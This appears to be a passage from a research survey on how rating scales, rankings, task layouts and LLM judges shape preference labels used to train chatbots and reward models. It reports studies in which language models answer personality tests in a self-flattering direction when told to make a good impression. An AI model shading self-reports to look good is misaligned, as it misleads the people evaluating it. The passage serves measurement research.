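A better test might be whether the answers fit other facts about the respondents. Parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion accounted for 44% of the variation in how much they valued self-direction over conformity when they ranked the qualities, and 27% when they rated them. However, Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) favoured ratings in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, whose subtitle refers to "the superior validity of ratings". By one estimate, rankings also take about three times as long. One compromise is to have people pick their most and least important values before rating the whole list, which spreads the ratings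 out more than rating alone.

A person's ratings and rankings can also imply different priorities. The table below gives invented answers from an annotator helping to decide what a medical chatbot should prioritize.

| Value | Rating from 1 to 7 | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 7 | 2 |
| Preventing harm | 6 | 1 |
| The patient's choice | 6 | 3 |
| Comfort | 5 | 4 |

The annotator rates each value by how much it matters in an ordinary conversation, so honesty, which always matters, gets a higher rating than preventing serious harm, which is rarely at stake. When ranking the values, the annotator imagines them in conflict and puts preventing harm first. Both answers are sincere, but a developer who treated the ratings as priorities, rather than using the ranking, would build a chatbot that tells a frightened patient the truth even when it would do immediate harm.

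The ranking is probably the better guide here because it covers the kind of conflict the chatbot would face. But it also breaks a tie between preventing harm and the patient's choice, and it would be the same if the annotator thought comfort didn't matter at all.

### Choosing one option and pricing the other higher

The annotator's two answers could be put down to two different readings of "important". Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found a similar conflict where the question left much less room for interpretation. They offered people pairs of bets such as these:

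- The safe bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The risky bet has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The bets are worth almost the same on average ($3.95 and $3.94). In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask at least as much for it as for the risky one.

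The students chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they later put a higher price on the risky bet. Of the 173 students, 127 did so every time they had chosen the safe bet. Carelessness would have produced mistakes in both directions, but when students chose the risky bet, they priced the safe one higher only about 6% of the time. They also reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them.

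Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with 14 students who played the bets for real money. Each student answered every question three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last. Even so, in 56% of the cases where students chose the safe bet, they put a higher price on the other one. An interview transcript shows that one student chose the safer of two bets three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the other at 500, 650 and 550 points. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, which they report in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

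In their explanation, people who have to name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds and the possible loss. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the prize has less influence. In a second experiment with 49 pairs of bets, people set higher prices for the risky bet when its prize was larger, but the size of the prize made no difference to how often they chose it. A larger possible loss affected choices but not prices.

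If this is right, people construct some of these preferences on the spot, and the answer format affects which features they consider. Researchers should therefore be cautious about asking annotators how much they would pay for a reply, since annotators might put the highest price on a reply they would not choose.

### Scores and comparisons of chatbot replies

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for the same kind of conflict in feedback on chatbot replies. They collected scores from 1 to 7 for single replies and, separately, comparisons in which annotators could choose either reply or "equal". The preference implied by the scores disagreed with the comparison in 58% of 500 pairs judged by people and in 59.4% of about 42,000 pairs judged by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model.

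These figures overstate how often people reversed a preference, because a pair also counted as a disagreement if one format gave a tie and the other a winner. Annotators also often disagreed when using the same format. A fourth annotator's comparison matched the verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when only one side had said "equal". Still, the annotators' reasons suggest that the format had some effect. In some cases, people gave higher scores to replies that contained a lot of information but preferred the more accurate reply when they compared two side by side.

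The evaluation format also affected which trained model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of several replies from the same chatbot. When people compared replies directly, the comparison-trained model's picks raised the original chatbot's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the score-trained model's picks raised it by 5.3. When people scored the replies instead, the gains were 4 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the score-trained model. The second difference is too small to mean much, but a developer who trains and tests with the same format could easily overestimate that format's benefit.

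Comparisons seem to produce more agreement between annotators. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (Stureborg, Chen and colleagues, 2024), crowdworkers judged replies to people's worries about vaccines. Each reply was supposed to build on an opinion the reader already held, such as strong support for the military. The researchers randomly assigned workers either to score single replies from 1 to 5 or to compare two replies, with "equal" as an option.

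| | Direct comparison | Scores from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 57.3% | 44.2% |
| Ties | 8.5% | 19.5% |

A tie in the right-hand column means two replies received the same score. When the researchers tried the scale themselves, they found it hard to tell "well tailored" replies from "very well tailored" ones. An annotator who gives two replies a 4 may well prefer one of them, but a five-point scale cannot record that preference.

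Fewer ties are an improvement only if the extra preferences are real. Agreement doesn't show that they are, because annotators can share a superficial habit such as favouring the longer reply. The choice of annotators also mattered at least as much as the format. For the next round, Stureborg and colleagues kept the comparisons but invited back only the most accurate 8% of workers, and gave them better pay and regular feedback. Agreement rose to 73.2%, a larger gain than from replacing scores with comparisons.

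### Models as respondents

Language models also answer differently when the scale changes. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, 210 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option". The models had to answer as particular survey respondents, and the prompt gave each respondent's age, politics and education. On a scale from 0 to 10, 74.5% of the answers were on the supportive side of 5. When the models could only answer yes or no, support fell to 60.7%.

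The models might have been biased toward the word "No", so the researchers replaced the answer words with digits. Support was 65.7% when 1 meant support and 58.7% when 0 did, so most of the drop remained. The drop may also have occurred because 5 was not the models' neutral point. If a model uses 6 as a neutral rating, counting every 6 as support would exaggerate its support on the longer scale.

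A second task partly addresses this, because it had human answers for comparison. The same models judged whether 213 news headlines were positive or negative. Their scores on a six-point scale were not consistently more positive or negative than people's, but their two-way answers leaned negative. The share of positive verdicts fell from 39.9% on the scale to 24.6% when the models chose between the neutral labels K and L. In this task the models also favoured the word "No". When the question was "Is this headline negative?", so that "No" meant positive, the positive share rose to 59.3%. People may lean the other way. Lu and colleagues cite a survey in Honduras where respondents were 13% more likely to say yes in a two-way format than on a continuous scale.

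Personality tests have a related problem, because a model can give itself a high score on every admirable trait. These tests normally use Likert scales, on which the respondent grades one statement at a time, for example from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, compared this format with a forced choice on six models. They put 120 statements into groups of three that were about equally flattering but described different traits, and had the models rank the statements in each group by how well they described the model. On the Likert scale, the models' scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness were almost identical, while in the forced choice most models scored clearly higher for conscientiousness.

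This could be a real difference that the Likert scale hid, but ranking forces a model to separate the statements in each group even if it has no preference. Li and colleagues also made a model answer again whenever it ranked all the statements equally, which removed the most direct sign of indifference.

Okada and colleagues tested more directly whether a forced choice reduces self-flattering answers. They had nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, play 50 invented people with known personalities. Each model took the test once when told to answer honestly and once when told to make the best possible impression. In one format, it graded 60 statements separately. In the other, it compared the same statements in 30 pairs, rating which was more accurate and by how much on a seven-point scale. The two statements in a pair described different traits but were almost equally desirable,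 so neither was the obvious choice for someone trying to look good.

Testing nine models on five traits gave 45 scores. On the Likert scale, all 45 moved significantly in the flattering direction. With the matched pairs, only four changed significantly, and many of the shifts were close to zero.

However, even under honest instructions, scores from the pairs generally matched the invented personalities less closely than Likert scores did, although most correlations stayed above 0.5. This may be partly because the pairs produced half as many answers. Okada and colleagues therefore recommend the pairs when a model has a reason to look good, and Likert scales when the aim is to recover a prompted personality under honest conditions.

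The method may be harder to apply to values than to personality. Honesty is desirable, so a model might endorse it either because the answer looks good or because the model is disposed to be honest. Pairing honesty with an equally admirable value would show which one the model ranks higher, but would give less direct evidence of whether it holds either value.

### Models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that rates or compares outputs in place of a person. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of them on 5,000 prompts with two replies each. Each judge scored each reply ten times, without seeing the other one. Even the most consistent judges gave their own most frequent score only 70–80% of the time.

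The scores were also crowded near the top of the scale. Some judges gave the rejected replies an average of 7 to 8 out of 10, which left little room to score the better ones higher. The scores were probably high because most replies look good when judged on their own. The table shows the results for Llama 70B, one of the better judges, on two scales.

| Result for each pair | Scale from 1 to 5 | Scale from 1 to 10 |
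|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply scored higher | 50.1% | 61.2% |
| Tie | 42.5% | 27.1% |
| Preferred reply scored lower | 7.4% | 11.7% |

Doubling the number of points on the scale removed over a third of the ties. Most of the newly separated pairs came out in the right order, but the number of pairs in the wrong order also rose.

Girrbach and colleagues propose reading the probabilities behind the score. A judge that writes "8" will also have given some probability to the other numbers on the scale. Their method multiplies each score *n* by its probability *p*(*n*) and adds up the results:

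S = Σ *n* × *p*(*n*).

Suppose a judge assigns a 60% probability to a score of 8 for each of two replies. For the first reply, it assigns 30% to a 9 and 10% to a 7, and for the second, it reverses those two probabilities. Both replies would usually receive an 8, but their probability-weighted average scores are 8.2 and 7.8. The weighted score also stays the same each time, because it doesn't depend on which number the software picks.

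The method usually matched or beat ordinary scores at picking the preferred reply, raising average accuracy by up to five percentage points. But it depends on the judge's probabilities being informative, and it failed completely for Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, which did not follow the new prompt. For such cases, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict quality from the judge's internal activity, which recovered some of the missing information. Developers also need access to the probabilities, which some companies don't provide. Stureborg and colleagues worked around this by having GPT-4 Turbo score each reply 100 times and averaging the scores.

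The weighted score still treats the steps between points as equal. It will also almost never give two replies the same score, even when they are equally good. Girrbach and colleagues left ties out of their tests. Their results therefore show that the method can find differences the ordinary scores miss, but not how often it reports a difference where a careful person would see none.

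## How the layout of a labelling task changes the labels

Labels can change even when the question and the possible answers stay almost the same and only the arrangement of the task differs. An annotation instrument is the whole labelling task as the annotator sees it, including the wording, the options, the number of screens and the order of the questions. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, introduced the term "annotation sensitivity" for the instrument's influence on the labels and on the models that learn from them.

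### Five layouts of one task

Kern and colleagues had people label 3,000 English-language tweets from an older dataset for hate speech and offensive language. A tweet could contain both. In late 2022 they recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, then labelled up to 50 tweets. Each tweet received labels from three people in each layout.

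| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| One screen per tweet, tick all that apply | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

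The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common layout, because it needs the fewest clicks. People may have ticked one box and moved on even when both applied. The order of the options may also have mattered, since hate speech came first, and seeing the two categories side by side may have made people focus on the difference between them. The study can't separate these explanations, and Kern and colleagues regret not including a version with the options reversed. The single screen also differs from the others in more than layout, because someone who ticks "hate speech" there doesn't have to say whether the tweet is also offensive. The other layouts require an answer to both questions.

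The order of the questions also affected the labels. People labelled slightly more tweets as hate speech when that question came first, both on alternating screens and in separate passes through the tweets. For offensive language, order made almost no difference on alternating screens, but the share fell from 59.0% to 54.4% when the question came in the second pass instead of the first. By then people had already labelled up to 50 tweets and may have been tired or bored. Order had a larger effect in an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, where people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

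### What the trained models inherited

The researchers then trained a separate BERT model, an older type of language model often used for sorting text into categories, on the labels from each layout. They used 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing. They compared the models' predictions using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

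For offensive language, the four models trained on separate questions agreed closely with one another (0.86 to 0.90), but less closely with the model trained on single-screen labels (0.68 to 0.75). So the difference in the single-screen labels carried over to tweets outside the training data. The single-screen model was also slightly less accurate at predicting offensive language, scoring 77.2% against 79.2% to 80.2% for the others, on a measure where guessing would score 50%.

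The hate-speech results are harder to interpret. The majority labels from different layouts agreed poorly (0.48 to 0.60), but models trained on the labels from each layout agreed much better (0.75 to 0.84). This is likely because a majority of three depends heavily on which three people labelled the tweet, while a model trained on thousands of labels averages out much of that variation. So some of the disagreement between layouts probably came from differences between the annotators. The study had no second group of annotators using the same layout, which would have shown how much.

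Models also did not score best on test labels from their own layout, as they should have if they had learned a distinct idea of hate speech from each layout's labels. But they generally scored worse on offensive language when the test labels came from the single screen, so two published accuracy figures can differ because of the layouts used to collect their test labels.

As with the survey experiments, these differences don't show which layout is right. If every tweet has one true label, the layout effects are errors. If it doesn't, each layout defines a slightly different concept, and a researcher who changes the layout changes the concept too. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a sum of parts:

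label = true value + difficulty of the item + the annotator's habits + passing circumstances.

For moral or political judgments, they allow the true value to differ between annotators. Repeated labels from several people can help estimate these parts. But if a layout shifts everyone's labels in the same direction, the shift would look just like a different true value, so detecting it requires trying another layout.

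### The same tweets labelled by language models

Many developers now have language models do the labelling. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven of them, including GPT-5.4, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. They kept the definitions and basic instructions constant and varied three things:

- whether the model answered the two questions separately, or together in either order
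- whether it saw tweets one at a time or in batches of six
- whether it also had to state its confidence in each label.

This gives 12 task designs, and each model completed each one three times. A sensible researcher might choose any of them. Batching, for example, cuts the cost by about three quarters.

The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by luck:

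κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of tweets on which two sets of labels match, and pₑ is the share on which they would match by chance. Suppose two designs each produce a hate speech label for 30% of tweets. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, both would be "yes" for 9% of tweets and both would be "no" for 49%, so pₑ is 0.58. If the labels match on 90% of tweets, κ is (0.90 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.76.

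That was also the median kappa when Reiter and colleagues compared two designs for the same model. When they repeated one design, the median was 0.91, which would mean matching labels on 96% of tweets in the invented example. Random variation between runs doesn't explain the drop, because they compared each design's most common label over three runs, which removes some of that variation. Agreement with the majority of human annotators was lower still, at 0.54.

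The estimated share of hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the 84 combinations of model and design. Much of that range comes from the models. GPT-5.4 averaged 18.6% across all its designs, and GPT-4o-mini averaged 39.8%. The designs also had large effects, which varied by model. Batching hardly changed how often GPT-5.4 found offensive language, but it cut the share by 20 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama model tested. For hate speech, batching raised the share in three models and lowered it in four, so no single correction would work for all of them.

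### Why repeating one setup misses the problem

Researchers often check a model's labels by running the same prompt again, which can make the labels seem more trustworthy than they are. Reiter and colleagues show why by breaking down the uncertainty. The table gives the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, for the estimated share of tweets in each category as they add sources of variation one at a time.

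| Sources included | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of 3,000 tweets | ±1.5 | ±1.7 |
| Plus repeated runs | ±1.6 | ±1.8 |
| Plus task design | ±11.1 | ±11.4 |
| Plus choice of model | ±12.8 | ±17.7 |

Rerunning the prompt only measures the small difference between the first row and the second. Averaging a hundred runs would remove almost all of that difference but none of the effect of the design, because all the runs use the same design. Labelling more tweets wouldn't remove that effect either. The exact margins depend on which models and designs the researchers included, but testing even one alternative design would reveal part of the problem.

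Reiter and colleagues conclude that asking the model how confident it is can't replace comparing designs, partly because the request itself changes the labels. It raised the share of tweets labelled offensive language by 2.3 points. Their detailed results suggest that confidence scores are still useful for finding doubtful tweets. When a tweet whose GPT-5.4 label changed between designs was compared with one whose label didn't, the first had the lower confidence about 93% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini's offensive-language labels, the figure was 71%. But a list of doubtful tweets doesn't show how far, or in which direction, another design would move the total.

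The models were more sensitive to the design than people were. The standard deviation (a measure of spread) across the five human layouts was 3.3 points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech, compared with 4.6 and 5.1 across the six model designs that did not ask for confidence. This comparison is rough because the layouts differed, and the human annotators never saw six tweets at once. The same change can also have opposite effects on people and models, which may be more useful for developers to know. Putting both questions together lowered people's offensive-language labels by 6.0 points and raised the models' by 2.7, so a pilot with human annotators is a poor guide to how a model will react.

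Reiter and colleagues did not train new models on any of these labels, so they did not test whether a classifier or reward model would inherit the differences, as BERT partly did.

### Six ways to give an opinion

In these experiments the layout changed labels by accident, but designers can also choose an interface in the hope of recording more of what people think. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, written up in 2022 and released in October 2026) compared six interfaces. Its 360 participants gave feedback on either news summaries or the colours of a photograph. After each round, an algorithm used the feedback to propose new versions, until the participant was satisfied or had completed 20 rounds.

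| Interface | Can it record a tie? |
|---|---|
| Rate one version on a slider | No |
| Compare two versions | Yes |
| Rate several versions on sliders | Yes |
| Rank several versions, one per place | No |
| Rank several versions, sharing places | Yes |
| Place several versions on a labelled scale, with gaps and shared places | Yes |

All six also had an "I don't know" option. In the summary task, people who had to rank without ties chose it about six times as often as people who could give versions the same rank, according to the researchers' statistical model. The difference in the photo task was in the same direction but small enough to be chance. Some people who couldn't report a tie in the summary task probably knew that two summaries were equally good and chose "I don't know" as the nearest available answer, so that answer meant something different in the two interfaces.

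People reported the most ties on the labelled scale. They also reported more ties when ranking several versions than when comparing two, partly because four versions make six pairs that could tie and two make only one.

Allowing ties in the rankings did not reliably change decision time, satisfaction or the quality of the final versions. However, the algorithm could not use ties, so the researchers discarded them, along with "I don't know" answers, before training it. The experiment could therefore test whether offering the option improved people's remaining answers, but not whether the ties themselves contained useful information.

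Ou and colleagues recommend the labelled scale, which records the order of the options and roughly how far apart they are. Their evidence is stronger for photographs than for summaries. For summaries, the algorithm's estimate of how much people liked the results was no higher with the scale than with the other two rankings. Comparing two versions took the least time per round, so people who want quick decisions may still prefer it.

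### Steering annotators towards the algorithm

If an algorithm can't use some answers, a developer can change the algorithm or try to change the answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught people a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. People then watched pairs of short clips and chose the better path.

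There are at least two reasonable ways to choose. One is to add up the points within each clip, which is what many learning algorithms assume. In that case, the chance of preferring clip 1 is

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the two totals. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with points as the scores. The other way is to judge regret, meaning how far the vehicle's moves fell short of the best ones available. Suppose the destination is ten moves away. A vehicle that drives three moves towards it scores −3. Another drives three moves away and picks up a coin, for a score of −2. The second has more points so far, but it is now 13 moves from the destination and can finish with only 35 points instead of 40. An algorithm that expects totals will misread a person who prefers the first vehicle for its better driving.

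The researchers tried three ways of bringing people's choices closer to one rule or the other. Showing the relevant number beside each clip worked for both rules, in groups of about 40 people. Training people to calculate the number also worked for both, though with only ten people per group. When the trained people moved to a different game, only the training in adding up points carried over. Regret is harder to calculate, and people who had learned to calculate it reported more trouble concentrating.

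The lightest intervention changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Both versions moved choices in the intended direction, but the shifts were small, each group had nine people, and only the shift towards adding up points was statistically significant. In a variant with random teleports, a question meant to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up made people judge its decisions instead. That could be a chance result, but it suggests that a designer can't assume a new wording will have the intended effect.

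Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their methods change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. This is convincing for the delivery game, where everyone had learned the same points and the researchers could check whether the algorithm recovered them. Even in that game, though, people trained to add up points followed that rule more closely than untrained people did, but the algorithm learned the game less well from their choices. The researchers attribute this to a weakness in the rule, which can make the true point values hard to recover from people's choices.

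A moral judgment has no such table of points. An annotator might choose the comforting lie when asked which reply to the frightened patient has the better immediate outcome, but choose honesty when asked which reply reflects better judgment. Both answers could be sincere, so neither question is a cleaner way to measure what the other measures. A developer who picks the question about outcomes because the algorithm handles it more easily changes what the data measures.

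Steering annotators is easier to defend when they have understood a question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each could apply their own meaning consistently, so repeating the question would not reveal the difference. Training them to use one meaning would improve the measurement, provided the developer wants to measure that meaning and says so when describing the data.

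Discouraging annotators from choosing a tie is harder to justify when a tie is their honest answer. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) instructed annotators to use the tie option "very, very rarely" and only for replies that were truly indistinguishable or equally poor. This may bring out weak preferences that a hurried annotator would have skipped over. But an annotator who finds it impossible to rank honesty against kindness can still easily tell an honest reply from a kind one, and so would probably have to choose one under this instruction. A low tie rate would then partly measure how well annotators followed the instruction.

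Suggested labels can influence annotators without any instruction. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who checked AI-suggested labels showed a weak tendency to leave errors uncorrected, and those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors.

Other researchers encourage annotators to draw on their own experience. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, had 104 people judge ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender on a five-point scale of harm. Some first had a short conversation with a chatbot about their connection to the topic, and could reread a summary of it while they worked. This group called 17.3% of the posts "clearly harmful", compared with 9.5% in the group that went straight to labelling.

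The conversation may have helped people notice harms they would otherwise have missed, or people may have taken it as a hint that the researchers wanted them to find harm. Munir and colleagues favour the first explanation because people agreed with each other less after the conversation, whereas a shared hint should have made their answers more alike. This evidence is not very strong, because people can respond to the same hint to different degrees, which would also spread their answers out.

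Comparing steered answers with one another can't settle such cases. A better check would use evidence from outside the labelling task, such as whether annotators still stand by their choices after seeing how a model trained on those choices behaves. Designers could also adapt the algorithm to the people instead of steering the people to fit the algorithm. In the delivery game, people who hadn't been steered already chose more by the quality of the driving than by the points in the clip, so an algorithm built around regret would have required them to adapt less.

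## What a single label hides when annotators disagree

Even in a well-designed task, people give different answers about the same item. Developers often have several people label each item, then combine their answers into a "gold" label that they treat as correct. They usually take a majority vote, but some average the scores or throw out items on which the annotators disagreed too much.

Suppose five annotators have to say whether the comforting reply to the frightened patient is helpful.

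| Source of the answer | What happened | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Meant to click "not helpful" | Helpful |
| Ambiguity | Assumed that the patient had asked for reassurance | Helpful |
| Reading of a word | Took "helpful" to mean informative | Not helpful |
| Values | Thinks a nurse should never lie to a patient | Not helpful |
| No opinion | Had to click something | Helpful |

The gold label is "helpful", by three votes to two. If the developer corrected the error and left out the annotator with no opinion, the label would be "not helpful", by three votes to one. With more facts about the patient, one annotator would not need to make an assumption, and a definition of "helpful" might change another's answer. The annotator who objects to lying would probably still object after both changes.

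Gold labels make sense when a question has one right answer. If five annotators each find it 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority answer will be correct about 94% of the time. But when people disagree because their values differ, adding annotators only measures more precisely which side is larger, and gives no reason to think the smaller side made a mistake.

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) that the single correct label is a myth and that disagreement contains information about the item. Plank argued in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022) that annotation projects wrongly try to minimise variation that can come from subjectivity or from several plausible answers, and that this affects training and evaluation as well as the data. Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues write in *Learning Who Disagrees* (2026) that standard practice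 still reduces people's judgments to one majority label.

### What annotators of chatbot replies disagree about

For a long time, outsiders could hardly study disagreement in RLHF data because public datasets had either one annotator per item or only the combined labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels for two datasets and released them with *Diverging Preferences*. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies and could call a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each reply from 1 to 5 in about 12,000 pairs, and the researchers inferred each annotator's preference from the difference between their two scores. The main public release of HelpSteer2 had left out the samples with the most disagreement.

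The researchers called a pair "diverging" if annotators preferred different replies and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, as were 24% in HelpSteer2. To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten types. A pair could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

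| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
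| One reply refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals because the model says it is unable | 4% | 4% |

Most of these causes are matters of style. Whether a gift recommendation needs 53 words or 356, for example, is not a moral question. Disagreements closer to moral values are mostly about refusals, and the figures for those depend heavily on which prompts the developers collected. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests, which probably explains why it has so many more disagreements about safety.

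Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from annotators' errors. Their evidence is suggestive but indirect, because they inferred the causes from the prompts and replies without asking the annotators. When they sorted the same examples, they agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of just under 0.6). Their list of causes also has no category for people with no opinion. Almost any two replies differ in length or format, so a researcher could easily have attributed a disagreement to length when an annotator had picked a reply at random.

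Even so, the list can help developers decide what to change. They could reduce disagreements about unclear prompts by adding context, and disagreements about length by letting users set the length. More annotators per pair would help mainly with the errors.

### How reward models and judges handle a divided vote

A majority vote records a three-to-one split the same way as a unanimous choice. The researchers tested whether reward models built on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, could still distinguish the two. They trained one model on the majority labels and another on each annotator's individual label. They also had an LLM judge compare the replies and allowed it to call a tie.

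The table gives the results for MultiPref. The reward-model columns show the average probability the model assigned to its preferred reply being better, and the last column shows how often the judge named a winner.

| How the annotators voted | Reward model, majority labels | Reward model, every label | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 79% | 67% | 73% |
| Mostly called a tie | 66% | 58% | 43% |
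| Divided | 80% | 66% | 74% |
| Divided, with strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 76% |

Training on every label made the reward model less confident overall, but it was still almost exactly as confident about divided pairs as about agreed ones. The judge called ties fairly often when the annotators had done so, but hardly ever when they disagreed about the winner. On HelpSteer2, the judge named a winner less often for divided pairs than for agreed ones, as it should, but the difference was small (57% versus 65%).

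A reward model that gives each reply a single number has nowhere to record that people are divided about it. The researchers therefore trained models to predict two numbers for each reply, an average reward μ and a spread σ, where a large spread means that people judge the reply very differently. To find divided pairs, they calculated

D = |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B),

where λ is a weight they tuned on separate data. A low D suggests a divided pair. Suppose λ is 0.5 and reply A's average is one point above reply B's. If both spreads are 0.2, D is 0.8, and most people probably prefer A. If both spreads are 2, D is −1, and many people probably prefer B. An ordinary reward model could give these two pairs identical scores.

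The new model picked the preferred reply about as accurately as the ordinary one, at 66% on MultiPref. Given one pair that divided annotators and one on which they agreed, it rated the divided pair as more divisive 62% of the time. The ordinary model did so 46% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. On HelpSteer2, the best of the new models reached 65%. The new models are clearly better at detecting disagreement, but they are still weak at it. They might be good enough to choose which pairs to send to more annotators, but a developer who deleted every pair they flagged would also delete many on which people agreed.

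Judges that pick a winner when annotators disagree also favour some policies over others. When annotators were divided between a reply that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the complying reply in 68% of comparisons and the refusal in 18%. Refusals that plainly stated an inability to help lost to other refusals 71% of the time. For unclear prompts, the judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to replies that answered several interpretations, and 6.9 to replies that asked the user what they meant.

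The researchers found the same tendencies in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests that an LLM judge scores. In 21 of the 50 prompts their model rated most divisive, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the ones that complied. In six others, a chatbot asked for clarification, and it lost five times. Six cases are very few, and newer judges may behave differently. But if the pattern holds, a chatbot that first asked what the frightened patient wanted to know would lose points for it, even if its developers had good reasons for that policy.

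Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This would stop judges from penalising reasonable policies, but the benchmark would no longer measure how a model behaves when people disagree. Those prompts probably matter most for testing a model's values, so they would need a separate test that doesn't score one side as the winner.

### When one person accepts several answers

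A single annotator may also think that both "harmful" and "not harmful" are reasonable labels for the comforting lie, because the instructions don't settle what counts as harm. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy and model how such a person ends up with one recorded answer.

It starts with the person's response set, which contains every option they would consider reasonable after careful thought. For a yes/no question the possible sets are {yes}, {no} and {yes, no}. The person may then make an error, for example by overlooking a reading under which "yes" would also be right, so the set they have in mind when they answer may differ from the considered one. Finally, a forced choice makes them pick one option from that set. In symbols,

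O = F(Eθ*).

Here θ* lists the share of people with each considered response set. E contains the probability that error changes one set into another, and F contains the probability of picking each option from a given set. O lists the share of forced answers that a researcher sees for each option.

An invented example shows how much F can matter. Two groups of annotators judge whether the comforting lie is harmful, and their response sets are identical. When both answers seem reasonable, people in the first group usually play safe and answer "yes", while people in the second usually give the reply the benefit of the doubt and answer "no".

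| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only "yes" is reasonable | 20% | 20% |
| Only "no" is reasonable | 30% | 30% |
| Both are reasonable | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of picking "yes" when both are | 80% | 20% |
| Forced answers of "yes" | 20 + 0.8 × 50 = 60% | 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 30% |
| Gold label | Harmful | Not harmful |

In each group, 70% accept "yes" as a reasonable answer and 80% accept "no". The groups differ only in which answer they pick when they accept both, but anyone who saw only the last two rows would conclude that they disagree about harm.

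If a tenth of the people in the same example who would accept both answers mistakenly overlook "yes", then 20% accept only "yes", 35% accept only the other answer and 45% accept both. The share who answer "yes" when forced to choose falls to 56% in the first group and 29% in the second. The error changes these results by a few points, while the difference in tie-breaking still separates the groups by 27 points.

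The opposite mistake is also possible. A third group in which 60% accept only "yes" and 40% accept only "no" would give the same forced answers as the first group. But its members really disagree, while the first group is mostly undecided between two acceptable labels. Collecting more forced choices would not reveal the difference, as with the "neither" answers in Saravanan and colleagues' proof.

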